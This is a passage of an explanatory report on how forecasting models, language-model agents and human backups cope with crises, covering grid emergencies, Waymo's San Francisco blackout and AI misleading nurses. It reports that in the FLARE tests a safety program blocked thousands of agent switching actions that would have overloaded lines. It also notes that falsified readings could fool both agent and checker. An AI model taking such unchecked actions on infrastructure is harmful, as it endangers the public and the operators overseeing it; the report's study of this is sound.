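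For each model, Windmann and colleagues divided its error under its worst fault by its error on clean data. Augmentation lowered this ratio in all three training runs on the traffic data, but on the air-quality and wind data it lowered the ratio in some runs and raised it in others. Adversarial training, which uses small changes chosen to increase the model's error most, lowered the ratio for air quality and wind, where noise caused most of the damage. It raised the ratio for traffic, where missing and frozen readings caused most of the damage.

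Augmentation made models only slightly less accurate on clean data, raising the average squared error by at most 0.005 on a dataset where ordinary training gave about 0.3. Averaging several models reduced error most consistently. The researchers tested one fault at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these methods would help against noise and missing readings together.

Training on simulated emergencies should work best when they cover most of what could happen, as the simulated line outages probably did on the small 14-bus grid. On a real grid, engineers could simulate each outage on its own but only a small share of the possible combinations.

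### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average error, distributionally robust training minimises the error under the least favourable distribution in a chosen set. In its most common form, engineers divide the records into groups and train for whichever group has the highest error:

minimise over θ: max E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y) | group g] over g = 1, …, G

As before, *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *ℓ* for the penalty on each prediction. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does badly.

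The utility's engineers might have to choose between two versions of the demand forecast. The first misses by 2% in ordinary hours and 18% in icy ones. The second misses by 2.5% and 7%. If 1% of hours are icy, their average errors are 2.16% and about 2.55%, so ordinary training, which minimizes average error, would favor the first. Worst-group training minimizes error in the worst group of hours, so it would favor the second, even though that version's error in ordinary hours is half a percentage point higher.

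The second version's average error on any mixture of ordinary and icy hours like those in the records can't exceed 7%, because the average of a mixture lies between the averages of its parts. If half of next winter is icy, the error will be 4.75%. The 7% limit doesn't apply to hours with both ice and false readings, which form a new group. It also depends on the estimate of 7% being accurate, and two days of ice a year provide just 480 hours in ten years, few enough for a large network to memorise.

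Jeon and colleagues compared GroupDRO, the best-known method of this kind, with ordinary training. On the constructed data, GroupDRO scored 63.3% and ordinary training 62.4% when models were trained from scratch; with pretraining, they scored 81.2% and 81.5%. On the natural data, GroupDRO scored almost 6 points lower than ordinary training when models were trained from scratch and about 3 points higher with pretraining. BPA, a related method that forms its own groups, scored more than 13 points lower than ordinary training on natural data when models were trained from scratch. These figures average over many shifts, including some that GroupDRO was not built for, so they are weak evidence against using it for a known group such as icy days.

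### Physical laws and other built-in rules

A physical law can supply knowledge that the records lack. One way to build it in is to add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × violation of the law

For a power-flow model, the violation is the power mismatch at each bus, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Engineers can calculate the penalty without knowing the correct answer, so they can apply it to simulated grids that no conventional program has solved. The penalty discourages violations but still allows them. A stricter design makes them impossible, for example by calculating the last flow at each bus from the others.

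Training a model to obey physical laws helps most when those laws determine the answer, as they do for how power flows through the remaining lines after one fails. The model still needs accurate data on which lines are in service.

No comparable law governs how much electricity people will use after a disaster. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) builds rules into forecasts of electricity demand and tests them on the COVID-19 lockdowns and on France's energy crisis in the winter of 2022–23. The paper treats the change in French demand as a break in the underlying pattern, so it doesn't rely on the built-in rules alone in that case and uses a version that keeps updating with new data.

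Many forecasting models include a simpler rule. They subtract the average of the recent data and divide by its spread, make a forecast, and then reverse both steps. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that such a model *f* satisfies:

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b, for any a > 0

If every recent reading is 20% lower, the forecast is also 20% lower. The model can therefore handle an overall level of demand that was absent from its training data. But if a storm cut power three hours ago and the model uses an average of the past three weeks, that average has barely changed.

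This rule can also make a model worse. When Bishi and colleagues added it to a traffic model trained only on weekdays, the relative increase in error at weekends shrank from 43% to 26%, but the weekend error rose from about 24.7 to 27.9 vehicles per quarter-hour. Windmann and colleagues found that a similar method reduced ordinary error on the transformer and traffic data but increased the relative damage from the worst fault on all four datasets, probably because a faulty reading distorts the average and the spread, and so affects the whole input.

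### Updating during the event

A model can also keep learning after the crisis begins. A simple version adds a correction *c* to every forecast and adjusts it each hour:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(yₜ − ŷₜ)

Here *yₜ* is the measured demand, *ŷₜ* is the corrected forecast, and *η* sets the speed of learning. If broken lines make the forecast 300 megawatts too high and *η* is 0.3, each hour removes 30% of the remaining error. After four hours the forecast is only 72 megawatts too high, even though the model receives no data about the broken lines.

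Updating a model doesn't always help, even with true data. *Severe but Harmless* tested a procedure that lets Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of data, adjust itself to each new stretch of traffic readings. The procedure was prepared on weekday data, where it reduced the model's training loss by 13.1%, but it increased the loss by 8.3% on weekend data.

Training on examples of the new condition helped much more. A network whose training data included weekends had an average weekend error of about 15 vehicles per quarter-hour, compared with 29 for one trained on the same amount of weekday data. Using the historical average at weekends gave an error of 21.6, which was lower than Chronos-2's with or without updating. An emergency would be a harder test, because weekends are not a crisis and forecasters know from the calendar when to switch.

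Some methods try to detect a break in the data and then discard what they have learned. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) applied this approach to hourly electricity demand around the start of a COVID-19 lockdown. Before the lockdown, one version reset itself about twice a day, apparently because it treated the daily rise and fall in demand as breaks.

False data are a greater danger because the model learns from them as readily as from accurate data. Suppose demand is normal but the meters read 200 megawatts too low. The correction above lowers the forecast until, after ten hours, it is 194 megawatts too low. The gap between the forecast and the readings, which could have alerted dispatchers to the error, has shrunk from 200 megawatts to 6. Learning more slowly would reduce the damage, but it would also delay the response to a real power cut.

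The utility could keep an unchanged copy of the model running beside the updated one. In this example, the copy's output would still differ from the meter readings by 200 megawatts. Dispatchers could then look for independent evidence, such as customers' calls, before letting the model learn from the new readings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that run computer networks, proposes a similar check that compares different kinds of evidence, but warns that readings from related sensors may match and still be wrong.

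### Does broad pretraining remove the problem?

A model trained on a vast range of data may encounter fewer unfamiliar conditions. Jeon and colleagues tested this idea with seven vision-language models, which were trained on pictures and text but received no further training for the task. The models averaged 82.3% on the constructed datasets but only 32.2% on the natural ones. An ordinary small network with pretraining and task-specific training scored 81.5% and 61.6%, respectively.

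GPT-4o, the best of the seven models on the natural data, averaged about 45%. On tissue scans it scored 58% when choosing between two answers. Another model's accuracy on simple shapes ranged from 49% to 86% depending on how the instructions were worded. These models date from 2021 to 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. They do show that good results on simple pictures don't guarantee good results on specialised images.

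Tests of time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of numerical records, are more recent. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, compared Chronos-2 with TimesNet, a network trained only on local data. Both forecast electricity demand a day ahead, with help from forecasts of inputs such as temperature. The researchers added random noise to those inputs, scaled to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast. These are the average errors for New England, in megawatts:

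| Information about the next day's inputs | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 230 | 264 |
| Noise at the typical error | 337 | 301 |
| Noise at five times the typical error | 986 | 707 |
| None | 464 | 567 |

Chronos-2 outperformed its competition with perfect inputs but not with very noisy ones. The same happened on data from California and another North American utility. With very noisy inputs, its error in New England was more than double its error with no information about the next day. A utility that distrusts its weather feed might therefore do better to disconnect it.

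Foundation models seem to cope better with missing information. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested three of them on 200 real local power lines, focusing on peaks in demand. The foundation models outperformed six other models, with Chronos-2 doing especially well, and adapted to the greater uncertainty when the researchers withheld weather data. False inputs may be harder to handle than missing ones because they can look normal.

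Accurate data about the crisis can help even more. In an example in *Chronos-2* (2026), a shop closes for a long period and its sales fall to zero. With data about the closure, the model forecasts a narrow range of sales and predicts the reopening, while a version given only the sales figures becomes very uncertain. Data on the share of homes with power could similarly help a demand forecast, if the model has learned to use it. The model's makers chose the shop example, so it doesn't show how large the benefit typically is.

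The worst results come from *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which damaged the input histories of 21 forecasting models in four ways. A short shock, or a break in the relation between variables, typically raised the three foundation models' squared error by no more than 8%. When the pattern of the data changed and readings went missing at the same time, their typical error rose by 46,000% to 87,000%, the three largest increases in the study. The error of an LSTM, a much older type of network, rose by only 9%, but on undamaged histories it was 42% higher than that of TimesFM, the most accurate foundation model.

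Those percentages exaggerate the practical danger. Even a forecast that repeats the last reading got about 27,000% worse, so many of the damaged readings must have been far outside the normal range, and a simple range check would probably have caught them. The foundation models ranked 10th, 17th and 18th of 21 for robustness, measured by median damage across all the faults.

Broad training data may still contain few crises. *xTime* (2025) attributes the poor performance of large time-series models on rare extremes to the fact that most of their training examples are normal. These models are also hard to test fairly, because their training data may include the test records. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, propose creating new fault scenarios at test time. They cite the Texas storm of February 2021, when record demand,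 frozen power stations and related sensor failures coincided, a pattern that random noise doesn't reproduce.

Fine-tuning a foundation model on local data does not reliably help either. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), it improved Chronos-2 on only 16 of 54 energy series, mostly the hardest to predict. On the easier series for total demand, accuracy fell and the model's predicted ranges contained the true value far less often.

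### Knowledge of disasters and action on bad data

A language model trained on hundreds of reports about past blackouts could remind dispatchers that ice can stop gas supplies, or suggest which substation to phone first. But to judge whether closing a particular switch is safe, it also needs the current load on each line, and the live data may be wrong. *DisasterBench* (2026) tests how well language models plan the steps of a disaster response, and warns that its results are not evidence of reliable autonomous disaster management.

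Newer models can be much better at acting on faults. *From Detection to Action* (2026) tested how well language models chose which pumps and valves to operate after a fault in an industrial mixing unit. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of 60 runs, but in only 60% of those with a sensor fault, where it chose bypass routes even though the normal route still worked. The later GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs, though both models are now old.

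Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, built a closer match to a grid emergency. After a simulated fault in a local grid, an AI agent (a language model that can request information and take actions) has to restore power by operating switches. It can consult sensor readings, customers' calls, fault indicators and repair crews. The researchers vary the quality of these reports while the true state of the grid stays the same. They score each attempt by its regret:

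R = (C − C*) / (C⁰ − C*)

*C* is the cost of the power cut under the agent's plan, *C\** is the cost under the best plan that a search program found, and *C⁰* is the cost of doing nothing. If these are 280, 200 and 1,000, the regret is (280 − 200)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.1. A regret of 0 means the agent's plan is as good as the best plan found, and 1, where the researchers cap the score, means it is no better than doing nothing.

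| Model | Average regret, complete and correct reports | Average regret, few and often wrong reports | 95th percentile, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.158 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.102 | 0.172 | 1.00 |

Every model matched the best plan in at least half of its attempts, but in its worst 5% each did little or no better than doing nothing. Changes to the grid's layout, local generation or load had no consistent effect, so bad reports were a greater problem than unfamiliar grids in these tests. With noisy reports, an idealised conventional restoration program did better than the best language model (0.054 compared with 0.089). All five models are small and well behind the leading models of late 2026, which might do much better on this task.

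The agents caused no physical damage because a separate program checked their actions. Before an agent could connect an area to a neighbouring supply, the program calculated whether this would overload a line, push voltages out of range or feed electricity into the fault. It blocked 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have caused a violation. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary ran this check on the true state of the simulated grid, which the agents had no access to. A real utility would have to run it on its own readings, so an intruder who falsified them could cause errors in both the agent and the safety check.

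## What happens when the human backup is overwhelmed too?

When a model abstains, the decision often goes to a person, who needs time to respond. In a crisis, hundreds of machines running the same software can need help within minutes of one another. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during a blackout in San Francisco, and the stopped cars got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews.

### The San Francisco blackout

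On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers, according to Fortune. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks.

Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city. When a car's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote agent, who suggests a safe action but does not drive the car. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes requests confirmation from an agent before the car crosses.

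Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes while they waited.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the city had only about 1,000, so that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

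Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times. SFCTA also records that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service that evening, directed the cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

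### Competing explanations

In the first days, several experts suspected that the loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from the remote agents. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

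In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates about two other causes. The cars' software may have rejected advice from the agents, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would have. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have had to free some cars before others could move.

Waymo's account supports Koopman's explanation, since it attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. The 53-minute wait in the city's evidence also suggests too few staff rather than a dead phone line, because a caller on hold has already got through. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline.

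Some of the cars may still have lost their connections. Records of when each car sent a request, when an agent received it and when the agent replied would settle this. A long delay before the request arrived would point to the network, and a long delay afterwards would point to staffing. But at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote agents it had for each car in operation, or when it would have more capacity.

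Waymo (2026) states that on 17 February about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not all of them were free to answer routine requests. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the 70 include a team that responds to collisions, deals with police and arranges towing.

Koopman's distinction between software and management is useful, but the two are hard to separate here because the software determined how often the cars requested help, while managers decided how many people would be available to respond. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. The software had handled individual dark signals before, but so many cars had never requested confirmation about them at the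 same time, and no test of one car could reproduce that.

A large blackout was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was not an edge case, because California loses power all the time.

### A queue that cannot catch up

Suppose the cars of an invented taxi company send 80 requests a minute during a blackout, and its agents can answer 50. If *λ* is the number of requests a minute, *μ* is the number the agents can answer, and *t* is the time in minutes, the backlog *B* and the wait *W* for a new request are:

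B = (λ − μ) t

W = B / μ

After 20 minutes, 30 × 20 = 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 600 / 50 = 12 minutes. The agents have worked at full speed throughout and answered 1,000 requests.

The backlog lasts longer than the surge. After the first 20 minutes, if requests fall to 20 a minute, the agents need another 20 minutes to catch up. If requests fall only to 45 a minute, catching up takes two hours.

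The table shows how the same queue would respond to several changes.

| Change | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 600 | 12 minutes |
| A fifth more agents | 80 | 60 | 400 | 6.7 minutes |
| A fifth fewer requests | 64 | 50 | 280 | 5.6 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 40 | 50 | Almost none | Very short |
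| A fifth of the agents lose their connection | 80 | 40 | 800 | 20 minutes |

Small changes have large effects because the backlog depends on the difference between two rates. Losing a fifth of the agents adds two thirds to the wait.

A waiting car can block other cars, which then send requests of their own, and the formula leaves out these extra requests. If every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the backlog after 20 minutes is about 740 instead of 600.

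A growing queue at least gives an early warning. In this example, 100 requests are waiting after only 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the wait passes two minutes. The company could set a rule to stop accepting new passengers at that point, much as Koopman recommended. The cars already on the road would still need somewhere to park, and some would need help getting there.

Agents can also reduce the harm by answering the most urgent requests first. If 30 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking emergency routes, the agents can deal with all 30 in under a minute. But they need to know which cars are in the way, and the firefighters waiting on the hotline are the people most likely to know.

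### Safeguards sized for independent failures

A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days can easily have far too few agents for a crisis. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs an agent 2% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 20 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4, and 35 agents are enough more than 99.9% of the time.

This looks even cheaper as the fleet grows. A fleet of 2,000 cars needs only 61 agents for the same coverage, not 70, because random ups and downs in demand from many cars partly cancel out.

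In a blackout, fluctuations in requests for help no longer average out across the fleet, because all the cars meet dark signals at the same time. If 30% of the cars need help at once, the smaller fleet has 300 requests for 35 agents, or 8.6 per agent. The larger fleet has 600 requests for 61 agents, or 9.8 per agent. Its shortage is worse because growth let it operate with fewer agents per car.

Even a weak correlation between cars can make the number needing help much more variable. If the correlation between any two of *n* cars is *ρ*, the variance of that number is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the cars were independent, the same correction that applies to test hours from a single storm. With 1,000 cars and *ρ* = 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to about 32. An engineer looking at pairs of cars on ordinary days might well dismiss a correlation of 0.05 as negligible.

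The invented utility has the same weakness if all its models rely on the same few dispatchers. On a calm evening, the fault detector passes them an occasional doubtful reading, and the demand forecast almost never abstains. In the ice storm, the forecast abstains, hundreds of doubtful readings arrive, customers report power cuts, and repair crews ask where to go, all at the same time. If the dispatchers caught 99% of bad forecasts on calm evenings, they would probably catch a smaller share during the storm.

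### Later tests of Waymo's changes

After the blackout, Waymo changed its software to give cars more information about regional outages. Its director of product management told the March hearing that Waymo can now also send a message to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals need not contact an agent. This seems sensible, because in the invented queue, cutting requests helped more than adding the same proportion of agents. But it removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, and the message can reach only cars that still have a connection. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to deal with urgent problems first.

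The next large failure, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. Crowds gathered for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area, blocking it for hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses. Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures, and instructions for crossing dark signals were little help with any of these.

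The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that some cars also ran out of charge while they stood still, and crews had to tow them away. If help is delayed, a car that needed only advice may therefore need a tow truck, which can also get stuck in traffic.

Large crowds do not always defeat the cars. Waymo told KQED that it had successfully served other major events, including football World Cup matches.

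On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its robotaxi service before suspending it at about 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* that several cars still caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, names two places where a car blocked traffic or broke down.

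This looks much better than the hundreds of long stops in December, but these sources don't show how much the response had improved. The November reports cover individual cars, while the December figure came from Waymo's data on the whole fleet.

As the next storm approached, Waymo paused its Bay Area service earlier, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts of heavy rain and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

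In effect, the whole fleet abstained. Pausing service keeps cars off flooded streets and leaves the remote agents with little to do, but it works only for events that someone can forecast, unlike a substation fire or an earthquake. It also removes a means of transport when people may need to leave an area, which matters more as fewer of them own a car. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on driverless cars.

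### Nurses and misleading predictions

People with enough time to respond can still be a poor fallback if a wrong prediction misleads them. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who studies brittle systems, tested this at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, according to the *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from the university's TDAI.

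Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Every case came with a display of vital signs and laboratory results, as Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains. The researchers compared four conditions:

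- no help from AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- notes by the AI that highlighted relevant data in the display
- both the prediction and the notes

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

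These percentages are relative to how well the participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose their average rating without it was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other cases, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8. A fall of 100% removes it, and a fall of 120% reverses it, so the participants worry more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

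The notes hardly changed the result when participants also saw the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the notes. The misleading predictions did harm even in cases that participants found easy without AI. Participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, though further analysis suggested that they had not simply left the decision to it.

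Whether such a tool helps depends on how often it misleads people. If every prediction were either correct, with a gain of 60%, or badly misleading, with a loss of 108%, the tool would help on average as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. With 5% misleading, the average gain would be about 52%. If a crisis raised that share to half, the average would be a loss of 24%. A hospital that tested the tool only in ordinary weeks would not detect that loss.

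The experiment is a limited guide to a control room because most participants were students, the cases were historical, and no patient depended on the answers. Experience may offer some protection. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, eye doctors judged images with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Trainees gave the right answer 66.5% of the time when the system was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. Experts also tended to do worse when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Morey and colleagues, however, write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

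For the utility, this means a dispatcher who sees a forecast of 1,800 megawatts may no longer reach the 1,450 they would have estimated alone. During severe weather, the utility could have dispatchers write down their own estimate before seeing the forecast. It could also hide the forecast whenever a monitor raises an alarm. The nurse experiment did not test either precaution, but both would be easy to try in a drill. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor predictions, so the drill should include accurate forecasts as well as wrong ones.

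### A backup on the same power supply

In San Francisco, the power cut left the cars needing help and also disrupted the mobile networks that could carry it. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), raises a similar concern on a larger scale. AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport and communications, but it also depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

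Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards now, before changes become too difficult and expensive to make.

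Suppose the invented utility's demand forecast runs in a data centre that draws power from the utility's own grid. After the ice storm, the dispatchers need the forecast to decide which districts they can reconnect without overloading the remaining lines. If the data centre has lost power, it can't produce a forecast until its own district is reconnected. The data centre probably has generators, so the problem might not arise for many hours, but the equipment that connects it to the control room may have only batteries. A printed table of demand by temperature and hour would let the dispatchers estimate demand without the data centre, though less accurately.

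A second network helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each of two mobile networks is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each network's downtime comes from power cuts that affect both, they are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, which is 50 times what a company would plan for if it assumed the failures were independent.

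To check whether a backup is independent, engineers can list what the main system and the backup each need, such as electricity, a phone mast, a building or a particular employee, and look for anything on both lists. Two mobile contracts may depend on the same mast, while a satellite phone with its own battery shares little with a mobile network.

### Staff, practice and a safe place to stop

Hiring enough agents for the worst day is expensive. In the invented queue, the company would need 60% more of them, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could instead train other employees to help in an emergency. If enough of them arrive after ten minutes to raise capacity from 50 answers a minute to 90, they face a backlog of 300 requests and clear it in 30 minutes. If they take an hour, the backlog could reach 1,800 unless the company has stopped cars from sending so many requests.

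Requiring a hotline does not solve this problem unless the rules also require enough people to answer it. A bill that US congressman Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026 would require driverless-car companies to provide emergency response plans and a 24-hour hotline, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Waymo already had a hotline on the night of the blackout. A limit on waiting time during a surge would be stricter, and companies could use simulated calls to test whether they meet it. The bill would also let officials keep driverless cars out of an emergency area, which would help even if nobody answered the phone, provided the cars could receive the instruction.

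Spare staff also need to know how to do the work without the model. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that training and career paths could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is near, which might leave too few people to do essential work. Crowston, who studies software developers, told Scientific American that people can perform well by borrowing skills from AI without developing those skills. If the same is true of dispatchers, a utility could gradually lose its human backup without any fall in everyday performance.

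The utility could keep its dispatchers in practice by hiding the forecast from them one evening a month and having them estimate demand themselves. An engineer would watch the forecast and step in if the estimate was dangerously wrong. If the dispatchers missed by 5% on average, against 2% for the model, the utility would know roughly how much extra generation to hold in reserve when the model abstains. Practice on mild evenings will not show how well they would do in an ice storm, so some exercises should simulate damaged lines and missing readings. Koopman similarly recommends that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

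When no human help comes, safety depends on what the machine does by itself. Automated-driving engineers call the state a car should reach in that case a minimal risk condition. Stopping is usually the safest choice for a single car that cannot handle a situation, but stopping in a traffic lane puts everyone behind it at risk. Smith has argued for years that the main standard on levels of driving automation should set a minimum for this state. Under that standard, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better description of a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not.

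A better safe state would be stopped in a parking space or at the side of a quiet street. The car would have to get there without a remote agent or a mobile connection, and before its battery ran down. It would also need to leave room for an ambulance, and hundreds of cars could not all stop on the same street.

Power equipment can have the same problem. Suppose the controllers at 30 wind farms, each producing 20 megawatts, disconnect their farm from the grid whenever they lose contact with the control room. This protects a farm that has a fault, and the grid can easily replace 20 megawatts. If an ice storm brings down the communications link that all 30 share, the grid loses 600 megawatts at once on a night when it has little spare power. A controller that kept the farm running while its local voltage and frequency readings stayed normal would avoid that loss, as long as those readings were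 accurate.
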